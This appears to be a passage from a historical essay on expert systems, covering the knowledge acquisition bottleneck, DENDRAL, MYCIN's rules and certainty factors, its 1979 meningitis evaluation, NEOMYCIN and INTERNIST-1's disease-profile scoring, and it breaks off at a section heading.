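# The knowledge acquisition bottleneck: expert systems, Cyc and the attempt to write judgment down as rules

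## Expert systems and the problem of getting knowledge into them, 1965–1980

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions in a specialist field, such as the diagnosis of lung disease, by applying explicitly written knowledge of that field. Researchers at Stanford University began work on the best-known early example in 1965, and by the early 1980s there were expert systems for medicine, chemistry, electronics and the configuration of computers. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, defined such programs by the large amount of specialist knowledge they apply to a problem. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, also required that a person familiar with the problem be able to follow the program's reasoning. He distinguished statistical pattern-recognition programs from expert systems, however well they performed, because people learn little from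 going through their algebra.

Finding out what experts know and writing it in a form that a program could use was slow and expensive, and it turned out to be harder than programming the reasoning. Researchers came to call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck because it limited progress more than reasoning power did.

### The parts of an expert system

Most of these programs store their knowledge as rules, if-then statements that a person can read and a program can apply. The rules, together with stored facts, make up the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, chains rules and facts to reach conclusions and contains nothing about the field itself. Imagine a knowledge base for houseplants with three rules:

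1. If the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, then the plant is overwatered.
2. If the plant is overwatered and the pot has no drainage hole, then the plant needs a new pot.
3. If the soil is wet and the room is cold, then the plant needs a warmer place.

Suppose the owner reports yellow leaves, wet soil, a pot without a drainage hole and a cold room. A forward-chaining engine starts from these facts and looks for rules whose conditions are met. Rules 1 and 3 apply, so the engine adds that the plant is overwatered and that it needs a warmer place. Now that overwatering is among the facts, rule 2 applies too, and the engine adds that the plant needs a new pot. The next pass adds nothing new, so the engine stops.

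A backward-chaining engine starts with a goal and no facts. Here the goal is to determine whether the plant needs a new pot. Rule 2 can reach that conclusion, but one of its conditions is overwatering, which rule 1 can establish. The engine therefore turns to rule 1 and asks the owner whether the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet. If both answers are yes, it concludes that the plant is overwatered, then asks about the drainage hole to decide whether the plant needs a new pot. It never asks about the room's temperature, because no rule connects temperature with a new pot. If the owner asks why the leaves matter, the engine can print rule 1 and the goal it serves.

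DENDRAL, the Stanford chemistry program, used forward chaining, while MYCIN, a later Stanford program that gave advice on infections, used backward chaining. Buchanan thought one advantage of forward chaining was that an expert could more easily foresee how a new rule would change the program's behavior.

Getting the rules out of the gardener is the job of the knowledge engineer, who questions experts and writes down what they know in the system's language. The term comes from the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he wrote that his colleague Donald Michie had called DENDRAL "epistemological engineering" in 1968, and that he himself had shortened the phrase to "knowledge engineering" to make it easier to pronounce.

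### DENDRAL and the case for specific knowledge

DENDRAL grew out of the search for life on Mars. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had been designing a computer-controlled mass spectrometer to analyze the Martian surface, as the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research* recounts. A mass spectrometer bombards a sample with electrons, breaks its molecules into charged fragments and records how many there are of each mass. The mass of the whole molecule can reveal which atoms it contains, but not how they are joined. Ethanol and methyl ether, for example, both consist of two carbons, six hydrogens and an oxygen, with a mass of about 46. Chemists tell such molecules apart by the pattern of their fragments.

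By 1964 Lederberg had worked out a way to list the structures that a given set of atoms can form. Feigenbaum, who arrived at Stanford in January 1965, wanted a concrete task for studying how scientists get from data to hypotheses, and Lederberg offered him this one.

*Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) described the program as it then stood. A planning stage scanned the spectrum for signs of particular chemical groups and made one list of groups that might be present and another of groups that could not be. A generator then produced every structure consistent with both lists, without repeats. The last stage predicted each candidate's spectrum, rejected candidates whose predicted spectra clashed with the data and ranked the rest.

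The planning rules were specific. A ketone, for instance, has a carbon-oxygen group of mass 28 between two carbon chains, and it tends to break on either side of that group. A ketone of mass 100 with chains of two and three carbons gives fragments of mass 57 and 71. Both fragments can carry the carbon-oxygen group, so their masses add up to the molecule's mass plus 28, and the program searched for pairs of peaks with that sum.

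The program did about as well as human chemists in a small contest. On one problem it found the right structure, while two graduate students gave sets of two and four candidates that included it, and a postdoctoral fellow missed it. On another problem the program failed, while the fellow gave two candidates, one of them correct. The program took two to five minutes per problem, and the chemists took fifteen to forty. The contest was too small to rank the participants, and Buchanan and colleagues conceded that the mass spectroscopists who rated the program equal to graduate students and postdoctoral fellows were sympathetic judges.

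Feigenbaum concluded from DENDRAL that such performance comes mainly from knowledge. In *How DENDRAL was conceived and born*, Lederberg remembered pressing him on the program's limits as a general intelligence. Feigenbaum replied, in Lederberg's paraphrase from memory, that "Knowledge, not tricks or metaphysical insight, is what makes the program effective". In a 1971 paper, the two men and Buchanan supported this view by analogy with people, who are weak general problem-solvers outside the areas they know. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert at reading mass spectra. By 1977 Feigenbaum had made it a design principle that a program's power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from the generality and power of its inference method.

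DENDRAL supports the principle, but only with qualifications. Its planning rules, which encoded a little chemistry, took about three-quarters of a second to run and saved ten minutes or more of later computing. But the program also had an unusually good method. Chemical structures have a mathematical form that lets a generator list them exhaustively, and few fields offer anything similar. More knowledge did not always help, either. When the team gave the planner identifying conditions for thirty amine fragments, the resulting list of exclusions was too long for the generator to handle, and they had to shorten it.

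PUFF, a program for interpreting lung tests, is a better example. Its builders removed MYCIN's rules about infections and used the same engine to run 55 rules about the lungs. One of these rules combined two signs of at least mild disease with two measures of enlarged lung volume to conclude, with a strength of 0.9, that the patient's obstruction was emphysema. On 150 cases not used to write the rules, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with an expert's roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the builders required. This agreement measures how faithfully the rules copied the expert's judgment, not whether the judgment was right.

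### The origin of the bottleneck

If a program's power lies in specific knowledge, then progress depends on how fast people can put that knowledge into it. Later writers usually credit Feigenbaum with naming this problem in papers from 1977 to about 1980. But in September 1969 Buchanan and colleagues, including Feigenbaum, had already called eliciting and programming new facts about mass spectrometry "one of the greatest bottlenecks" in their system of chemists, programmers and program. They expected many artificial intelligence programs to have the same problem. Feigenbaum's 1977 paper lists acquiring knowledge, along with representing and using it, among the main technical issues of the new craft. In 1981 Buchanan described knowledge acquisition as a recognized issue because it had proved difficult and slow.

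The 1969 memo includes a condensed dialogue that shows how the time was spent. A chemist and a programmer are working on ketones at a teletype. The chemist names three processes that dominate ketone spectra. The programmer, puzzled by much of the vocabulary, writes them down and leaves to code them, knowing he will get them partly wrong. At the next session the chemist finds a peak he cannot explain, and after much time the two trace it to a misunderstanding and some programming errors. The chemist has also remembered two more effects while reading the night before, one of which depends on which of two fragments is larger. The programmer adds that rule, but within a few months he has to restate it after poor results, because size alone was not enough.

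When the team tried the rules on real spectra, those for ketones failed on methyl ketones, in which one of the expected strong peaks hardly appears. The chemists tended to blame the data, suspecting an impure sample, a typing error or a careless operator, but the data were seldom at fault. Work on ethers, another class of compounds, went so badly that the team had to start again with broader categories. Working through the new concepts and counterexamples typically took weeks at the console, and the team could not be sure that the whole approach was sound.

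Part of the delay arose because the chemistry was at first written into the program's procedures, so every change meant reprogramming. Buchanan moved it into tables of explicit rules, and the chemist could then try many changes in a session of an hour or two. Lederberg regarded this separation of knowledge from procedures as the shift that later became standard for expert systems. But the bottleneck remained, and he put debugging and validation at 90 percent of the effort.

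The remaining delay arose because some of the knowledge did not yet exist, which the word "bottleneck" tends to hide. Buchanan and colleagues wrote that neither textbooks nor experts had a well-organized theory of mass spectrometry, only principles and generalizations with ad hoc exceptions. The chemists discovered gaps in their theory when they had to state it exactly for the program. Some of what went into DENDRAL was therefore new chemistry that they worked out under questioning, and a faster interview would not have produced it.

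### Labor, brittleness, coverage and upkeep

Four difficulties with expert systems are worth separating, because a remedy for one may not help with another. People often use "the bottleneck" to mean everything that went wrong with these systems.

The bottleneck proper is the work of writing the rules in the first place. Buchanan reported Michie's estimate that one system's knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, once people had found and corrected the errors. He thought MYCIN's rate was comparable, although 450 rules in two years is closer to four a week. At these rates, one team would need between four and ten years to write a thousand rules. PUFF was built much faster and took less than 50 hours of the expert's time, but it had a ready-made engine and covered a very small subject.

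Brittleness means failing badly, and without warning, on cases slightly outside those the rules were written for. If the houseplant program is given a bog plant, which thrives in wet soil and whose old leaves yellow every autumn, it will recommend a new pot, just as it would for any other plant with those signs, because none of its three rules checks whether the plant is a kind they cover. Buchanan observed that the programs of his day contained little information about their own limits and gave users little guidance on whether a new problem fell within them. MYCIN could warn a doctor that too many facts were missing, but it is harder for a program to recognize that a complete set of facts describes the wrong sort of case.

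Coverage is the share of the cases or knowledge in a field that the explicit rules handle. The houseplant rules, for example, don't cover leaves that turn yellow from lack of nitrogen. Low coverage need not be dangerous if the program stops where its rules stop, but it becomes dangerous when the program is also brittle. Coverage is also hard to measure, because somebody has to know what is missing. DENDRAL offered a rare chance to check. A chemist listed 30 amine fragments, believing the list was complete, and a program that generated them systematically found 31. Medicine has no such generator, but INTERNIST's builder estimated that the system, the widest in medicine during the period, covered about 30 percent of internal medicine after more than ten years of work.

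Upkeep is the work of keeping rules correct after the first version is finished. Self-watering pots, which need no drainage hole, would make rule 2 wrong even if nobody changed it. Buchanan expected a large knowledge base to be as hard to maintain as to build. Drugs, microbes and measuring devices change, and new rules can conflict with old ones too subtly for a program or a knowledge engineer to notice. MYCIN's builders dealt with the conflicts by letting only one physician at a time make changes, which kept the rules consistent but created another queue.

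### Knowledge that experts cannot state

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot readily state. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognize a face among thousands but cannot say how. Feigenbaum wrote similarly that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but he concluded hopefully that a patient second party could bring this private knowledge to light by working through many specific cases with the expert. The DENDRAL sessions give this some support. The chemist left two effects out of his first account of ketones and remembered them only when he went back to the literature before the second session. The sessions cannot show that the method always works, and the program of writing judgment down as rules depends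 on how often it does.

A harder case is learning to tell male chicks from female. Denny Brown, who had worked at the expert-system company Teknowledge, described it at a 2018 meeting of pioneers of the field, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). He said that skilled sorters cannot explain what they see. A novice guesses, is told "right" or "wrong", and in time sorts well without being able to explain it either.

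Brown argued that trained neural networks learn in the same way. They acquire learned judgment, which comes from the network's weights and not from written rules. This avoids interviewing an expert, but it also loses the expert's rules and explanations, because the labels on a network's training examples usually don't include them. Feigenbaum told the same meeting that his generation had wanted a "gold bar" from a doctor, expertise together with rules of judgment, whereas a network learns from "gold dust", a hundred thousand labeled examples. Peter Friedland, another veteran of the Stanford work, added that some two hundred lung cases had been enough for the earlier program because each came with the doctor's explanation.

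The missing explanations matter for oversight, in which people, or systems they trust, check whether an AI's outputs and reasons are sound. Someone overseeing the houseplant program can read rule 1 and dispute it, but someone overseeing a network has an answer and, if the network is a modern language model, perhaps a fluent explanation that may or may not describe what produced the answer. To turn learned judgment into reasons that someone can check, people again have to put into words what a skilled judge does without words, then test that description against cases, as the chemist did with his notebook of spectra.

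## MYCIN: medical judgment written as rules, 1972–1983

DENDRAL kept some of its chemistry in rules but much more in ordinary program code. In the spring of 1972, physicians and computer scientists at Stanford began to discuss whether rules alone could capture a medical specialist's judgment. Their program, MYCIN, advised doctors on antibiotics for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, and for bacteremia, an infection of the blood. Edward Shortliffe described the first version in his 1974 dissertation. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collected the project's experiments, including those that went badly.

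### How MYCIN chose antibiotics

In the first day or two of a severe infection, the laboratory often cannot identify the organism responsible, so doctors choose drugs that cover the most likely organisms and any others too dangerous to miss. MYCIN's top rule followed the same plan. It directed the engine to gather information about the patient's cultures and current drugs, determine which organisms already growing in the laboratory needed treatment, and look for circumstantial evidence of others before working out a prescription.

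Chaining backward from these goals, the engine usually asked the doctor 50 or 60 questions per patient. MYCIN had 120 organisms on its list, but its rules linked evidence directly to only 25 of them and relied on tables and earlier cultures for the rest. The choice of drugs also depended on each organism's sensitivities, the patient's allergies and the patient's response to earlier treatment. If-then rules were not suited to comparing whole combinations of drugs, so the team used specialized procedures for that step.

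William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, later studied the rules closely. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, printed several of them in simplified English. Rule 535 has five conditions:

1. The infection that needs treatment is meningitis.
2. The evidence about its cause is only circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
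5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is evidence that the cause is pneumococcus (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

### Certainty factors

The numbers in Rule 535 are certainty factors. A certainty factor lies between −1 and 1 and measures how far a piece of evidence changes belief in a conclusion, not how strong the belief then is. For favorable evidence, it is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

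CF ≈ (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Here P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards. Evidence that raises the probability of an organism from 0.2 to 0.6 removes half of the doubt, so the certainty factor is 0.5.

If two rules support the same organism with factors of 0.7 and 0.4, the first leaves a doubt of 0.3. The second removes 40 percent of that doubt, or 0.12, so the combined factor is 0.82. Positive factors a and b combine to a + b(1 − a), in either order. When one rule's conclusion was another rule's condition, the engine multiplied the factors. It also disregarded support below 0.2, so that it would not question the doctor about remote possibilities. For instance, an organism supported only by two rules with factors of 0.1 each was dropped, because they combine to 0.19.

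This arithmetic treats every rule as separate evidence. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, showed when that is correct by translating each factor into a likelihood ratio, λ, the number of times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive factor equals 1 − 1/λ, so 0.7 corresponds to a ratio of about 3.33 and 0.4 to about 1.67. Their product is 5.56, which translates back into 0.82. But multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent among patients who have the organism, and also among patients who do not.

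Heckerman illustrated the danger with news of the Chernobyl disaster. If radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths, people have good reason to believe it, but much less once they learn that all three reports come from one source. The formula gives the same result in both cases. Three reports with certainty factors of 0.7 each combine to 0.97, even if two are copies of the first.

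Independence among patients who do not have the organism is even harder to satisfy. "Not pneumococcus" lumps together every other cause of meningitis. Two signs that are unrelated within each disease might still be correlated in this mixed group, because both are common in, say, its tuberculosis patients. Heckerman considered the condition essentially impossible to meet with more than two hypotheses, and MYCIN had 120 organisms. Researchers had devised certainty factors to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of a simple probabilistic method then common in medical programs. But that method assumed less, because it required independence only within each disease.

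In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book, Buchanan and Shortliffe explained that they had wanted MYCIN's rules to overlap so that one missing test would not derail a diagnosis. But when all the tests were available, nothing in the program stopped it from counting the same evidence twice. The people writing the rules had to notice the overlap, then merge the rules or lower their certainty factors. These factors were supposed to let an expert write each rule without thinking about the others, but in practice setting them required checking the other rules for overlap.

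Rough numbers were good enough for MYCIN because it only had to sort organisms into broad groups by strength of evidence. The experts needed no more than four or five degrees of strength, and the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 hardly mattered. But a factor could be high either because an organism was a probable cause or because failing to treat it would be disastrous, and specialists were unwilling or unable to give separate figures. Someone reviewing Rule 535 therefore cannot tell how much of the 0.3 for pneumococcus reflects caution rather than probability.

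Eliciting estimates from physicians was also difficult. Heckerman noted that they prefer to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom, whereas MYCIN's rules generally ran from the symptom to the disease. Shortliffe himself came to favor networks grounded in probability theory, which record which beliefs depend on which others, and he and Heckerman recommended them in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. The builders of Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense, also rejected certainty factors.

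### Getting the rules from physicians

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) wrote in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* that the meningitis rules drew on the experience of infectious disease specialists, published series of cases and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals. Someone still had to turn this material into rules. By 1974 a user could type a rule in near-English. In one recorded session, a user entered the rule that a rod-shaped, gram-negative organism (one that does not hold a certain laboratory stain) was probably *Bacteroides* if it grew without oxygen, came from the blood and had entered through the gut. The program asked how certain this was on a scale of 1 to 10, and the user typed 9. It then printed the rule back for the user to approve, with the stain and the shape as separate conditions and a certainty factor of 0.9.

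*Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the 1984 book, describes the cycle of revising and testing rules that took up much of the team's time. The expert told the knowledge engineer what to add or change. The engineer changed the rules and reran old cases from a stored library, often overnight, to see whether the program's advice had changed. If it had, the two discussed the problems and began again. If not, the expert tried new cases until something went wrong, which started another round. In the early years, changing the program itself took even more time, because the experts kept bringing kinds of knowledge that it could not yet handle.

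The builders had hoped that a physician could write a rule without knowing the other rules or how the engine worked, but this proved only partly possible. Some experts wanted to see similar rules before settling on a certainty factor, so that they could place the new evidence between stronger and weaker evidence. Experts sometimes also needed to know how the engine would use a rule before they could predict its effect on the advice.

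The team counted how often each rule succeeded on the test cases and found some that never had. Some of these contained mistakes, but others covered rare circumstances that no test patient had. The team kept the rules for rare circumstances, even though the test cases could not check them, because it reasoned that much of an expert's skill lies in knowing about unusual cases.

Besides its 450 rules, MYCIN ended up with about a thousand facts in tables. Buchanan and Shortliffe reported that students wrote six dissertations on MYCIN and related programs, and that people not working for degrees put in at least as much effort. Some of this work went into explanation, tutoring and general tools rather than the medical rules. Even so, the builders concluded that they had underestimated the intellectual effort a good knowledge base takes. Their attempts to let physicians work without a knowledge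 engineer had largely failed.

### The 1979 evaluation

An earlier test of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the right treatment. For the meningitis test, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases included at least one bacterial, one viral, one fungal and one tuberculous infection. Yu and colleagues ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case and gave the same summaries to five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the hospital had given, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

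Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that one prescriber was a computer. Each judge first chose a treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

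| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the prescription (of 10) | Cases in which the prescription failed to cover a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
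| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, while the five specialists averaged 55.5 percent. The hospital's own doctors had also covered every treatable organism, but they did so by prescribing freely. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of those.

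Most of the judges' complaints reflect how much good doctors disagree, so a score of 65 percent does not mean that MYCIN was wrong in 35 percent of cases. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the judges had done, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked the prescription unacceptable. MYCIN beat the best of the specialists by two ratings out of eighty, on ten patients, which is too small a margin to show that it was better than they were. The study does support the conclusion that MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis were about as good as those of Stanford's specialists, which is a remarkable result for a few hundred rules.

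The judges saw only the prescriptions, so the study did not test the reasoning behind them. Every patient had meningitis, so it also did not show what MYCIN would do with a patient whose illness it was not designed to treat.

### Why hospitals never used it

The team retired the infectious disease rules in 1978, before the evaluation appeared, and never carried out its original plan to test MYCIN on the wards. Buchanan and Shortliffe admitted they had believed that if they built a program that performed well on an important problem, the world would take it up.

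Doctors had many reasons not to use MYCIN. They had to type answers to dozens of questions, some of them about laboratory results already stored on other computers in the same building. If they knew of a decisive fact, they had to wait for the program to ask about it. Telephoning a specialist was quicker. The program ran only on expensive research computers and covered too few diseases to justify the cost. The physicians the team saw every day, at a teaching hospital, either did not need the help or did not want it. After the first three years, only the computer science side of the project found funding.

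Upkeep was another obstacle. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958, asked experts whether someone could sell MYCIN to doctors on cassettes. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reported that some would have agreed if somebody kept the knowledge base current. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease, for example, only after the program was finished. If a doctor entered the name of a new bacterium, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". Other experts thought the program was fit only for experiments because it could not detect its own limitations.

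### The cholera patient

McCarthy illustrated those limitations with a case of cholera. If a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, the program recognizes the bacterium and recommends only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up, because cholera causes severe diarrhea and the urgent treatment is to replace the lost fluid.

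MYCIN could fail a cholera patient even if all its rules about tetracycline were true. It had information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but it could not represent illness or death. Its rules worked from the organism to a drug that kills it. This was reasonable for the infections they were written for, since a doctor was looking after the rest of the patient. In cholera, treating the rest of the patient is more urgent than killing the organism, and the engine could not have worked that out from its knowledge base.

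The failure is a clear case of brittleness. In its reply about a new bacterium, the program at least stopped at the limit of its vocabulary. Its vocabulary included cholera, but it lacked the necessary knowledge of the disease, and its advice looked just like its good advice on meningitis. McCarthy found a cruder example when he told MYCIN that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient and the program accepted it.

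How much this matters depends on who is using the program. McCarthy acknowledged that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhea, and he suspected that programmers were too quick to think their users were idiots. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as the user had some and understood the program's limits. But a user who already knows where the program's advice will fail needs that advice less.

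### Rules without their reasons

MYCIN's builders did not expect doctors to take its advice on trust, so they let a doctor answer any question by typing WHY to see the rule behind it. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a compromised host, someone with weakened defenses against infection. The first WHY showed that the answer would help establish whether the patient was immunosuppressed. The second showed that this was relevant to whether he had received corticosteroids, and the third produced a rule under which corticosteroids in a patient with bacterial meningitis are evidence for *E. coli* (0.4) and some other bacteria.

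The program could not go on to tell the doctor why steroids should suggest *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to bacteria that normally live in the body, but the rule did not include this reason.

Clancey had run into the same problem within months of joining the project. In April 1975, as he recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he wrote an essay about a rule against prescribing tetracycline to young children. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. He explains the reason in his 1983 account, where the rule applies to patients under eight. Tetracycline binds to minerals in growing bones and teeth, which permanently discolors the teeth. People consider this undesirable, so doctors avoid the drug in children.

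If a patient is six years old, a reviewer can confirm that MYCIN applied this rule correctly when it ruled out tetracycline. But the reviewer cannot learn from the rule whether eight is the right age, or whether the harm to be avoided is death or discolored teeth. The severity of that harm matters when a child has an infection that might be fatal without the drug. As Clancey pointed out, a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can decide to break it, while MYCIN could only apply it. A readable rule therefore lets a reviewer trace what the program did, but the grounds for accepting the rule have to come from the reviewer's own knowledge or from trust in its author. The houseplant rules are easy to dispute only because most people already know what wet soil does to roots.

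The team came to much the same conclusion about its own rules. When asked why the team did not publish them for physicians and students, Buchanan and Shortliffe replied that this would not help them, because the rules left out too many causes and were not readable as text. Rule writers could attach a justification and references to a rule, but the program could only print these, not reason with them. Physicians who were asked to justify rules that they believed and followed very often could not.

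A reason that satisfies people may also be false. Teachers had long told medical students that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Clancey noted that biologists had discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember a correct rule. Each explanation added to a knowledge base therefore needs checking too.

### What NEOMYCIN made explicit

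Clancey made these discoveries through GUIDON, his program for teaching medical students with MYCIN's knowledge base. GUIDON could not explain why a rule was true or why an expert would use it at a given moment. Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. *Support* is the reason a rule holds, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth. *Structure* is how the concepts in the field are related. *Strategy* is the plan for deciding what to consider next.

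Rule 535 hides some of each. Its first three conditions make the engine establish that the infection is meningitis, and that it is bacterial, before it considers particular bacteria. This is a diagnostic strategy, but it is written as if it were evidence. The age condition assumes that children are not alcoholics, so that the program doesn't ask the doctor whether a child is one. Only the last condition is about the cause of the infection, and it leaves out the mechanism, which is that drinking weakens a patient's defenses and makes it easier for bacteria from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs. All five conditions have the same form, so a reader has to work out which one describes a medical cause.

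Some of MYCIN's apparent strategy was accidental, because it tried rules with the same kind of conclusion in the order in which people had entered them. If a student asked why it had brought up alcoholism before steroids, the correct answer might be that the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

In NEOMYCIN, Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger separated the strategy from the medical rules and wrote it in terms that mention no particular disease, so a student could learn the strategy as well as watch its results. One such rule is to pursue the unusual causes of a hypothesis, if it has any. They also made the structure explicit, in a taxonomy of diseases with labeled links for relations such as cause and subtype. If the current hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the engine looked up its unusual causes, found *Listeria* and two groups of gut bacteria, and investigated each. It also asked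 broad questions before narrow ones, as physicians do, so it would ask whether the patient was a compromised host before asking about a low white cell count.

Clancey compared NEOMYCIN with DENDRAL and several other programs and found that none of them represented the causal models or studies that justified their rules. Someone checking NEOMYCIN could therefore examine why it asked a question, but would still have to look elsewhere for reasons to believe its medical rules.

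Even this much took many hours with the original authors, who had to help work out what each condition was for. Clancey warned that the new scheme might turn experts into taxonomists of their own knowledge, and that they would need considerable help with the job. By 1993 he had noticed another problem with spelling out the reasons behind a rule. Physicians often ask a general question first to save time, and NEOMYCIN had a rule for doing so. Replacing that rule with the exact conditions that make it sensible, such as being in a hurry and looking for something rare, would require the program to know how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. The program would also no longer ask the general question in situations its authors had not foreseen.

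## Diagnosis across internal medicine: INTERNIST-1, QMR and DXplain, 1974 to today

MYCIN covered a few severe infections. In the early 1970s, a group at the University of Pittsburgh set out to cover diagnosis in all of internal medicine, the branch that treats adults without surgery. Jack Myers, who had chaired the university's department of medicine for fifteen years, started the project with Harry Pople, a computer scientist. Myers explained in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that they began it because the field had grown too large for one person to know, and because busy doctors often failed to think of an unusual disease even when they knew the facts that pointed to it.

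Pople first had to learn how a diagnostician works. Myers took him through dozens of hospital cases with known answers, explaining at each small step what the information meant and why he was considering certain diseases. It felt to him like psychoanalysis. People jokingly nicknamed the project "Jack in the box".

Pople built the anatomy and disease mechanisms from these sessions into a first program, which was slow and often got stuck in loops. Randolph Miller joined as a medical student in 1973, just as the others were giving up on it. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects*, Miller (2010) explained that the program searched for a single explanation of all the findings, so it could not settle on an answer for a patient with two unrelated diseases, and that its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings.

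Myers believed his own explanations had contributed to the problem. He had brought in anatomy so that Pople could follow each step of his reasoning. This made the explanations a poor specification for a program, because diagnosticians consciously use anatomy in only a minority of cases. They know that the liver lies under the right side of the diaphragm and seldom have to think about it.

### Disease profiles

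The program that replaced it, INTERNIST-1, left out most of the mechanisms. Its knowledge base consisted mainly of disease profiles, which are lists of the symptoms, signs, test results and risk factors that doctors have reported with each disease. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, described the three numbers behind the program's scores:

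- *Evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding suggests the disease. At 0 the finding is too common to help, and at 5 it occurs in no other disease.
- *Frequency*, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. At 1 they rarely have it, and at 5 essentially all of them do.
- *Import*, from 1 to 5, belongs to the finding alone, whatever the disease. Doctors can easily disregard a finding of import 1, but the final diagnosis has to explain a finding of import 5.

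In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, fever has a frequency of 4 because most patients with the disease have a fever, and an evoking strength of 0 because patients with many other diseases have one too. Unlike most of MYCIN's rules, the profiles record the relation between finding and disease in both directions. A person can read and correct each entry just as they could an if-then rule.

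The program scored each disease by adding points for each of the patient's findings that the disease explained. It subtracted points for each one the disease did not explain, and for each finding the disease should have produced but the patient did not have.

| Value | Finding present and explained (by evoking strength) | Expected finding absent (by frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (by import) |
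|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

In this example, a patient with a history of alcoholism has jaundice, a fever and a tender upper right abdomen but has not been vomiting. The program considers only two diseases, alcoholic hepatitis and a gallstone blocking the bile duct. The hepatitis values below come from the real profile, but the gallstone values and the import of 3 for alcoholism are invented.

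| Finding | Alcoholic hepatitis | Gallstone |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholism: present | evoking strength 2: +10 | unexplained, import 3: −10 |
| Jaundice: present | evoking strength 1: +4 | evoking strength 2: +10 |
| Tender abdomen: present | evoking strength 2: +10 | evoking strength 2: +10 |
| Fever: present | evoking strength 0: +1 | evoking strength 0: +1 |
| Vomiting: absent | frequency 4: −15 | frequency 3: −7 |
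| Total | 10 | 4 |

The program then had to decide whether the two diseases were rivals or the patient might have both. It treated them as rivals if together they explained no more than one of them did alone. Here hepatitis explains everything the gallstone does, as well as the alcoholism, so they are rivals. The program accepted a diagnosis only if it led its nearest rival by at least 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points for a finding unique to one disease. Hepatitis leads by 6, so the program would ask more questions, choosing those most likely to separate the two scores.

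Suppose a scan then shows a stone in the bile duct, with an evoking strength of 5 for the gallstone and an import of 5. The gallstone rises to 84 points and hepatitis, which cannot explain the stone, falls to −30. Each disease now explains something the other does not, so they are no longer rivals, and the program accepts the gallstone at once because it has no other rival. It then sets aside the jaundice, tenderness and fever as explained and goes on to the alcoholism. Hepatitis no longer gets points for those three findings, so its score is now 10 − 15 = −5, even though the patient may well have both diseases.

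### Fifty person-years of reading

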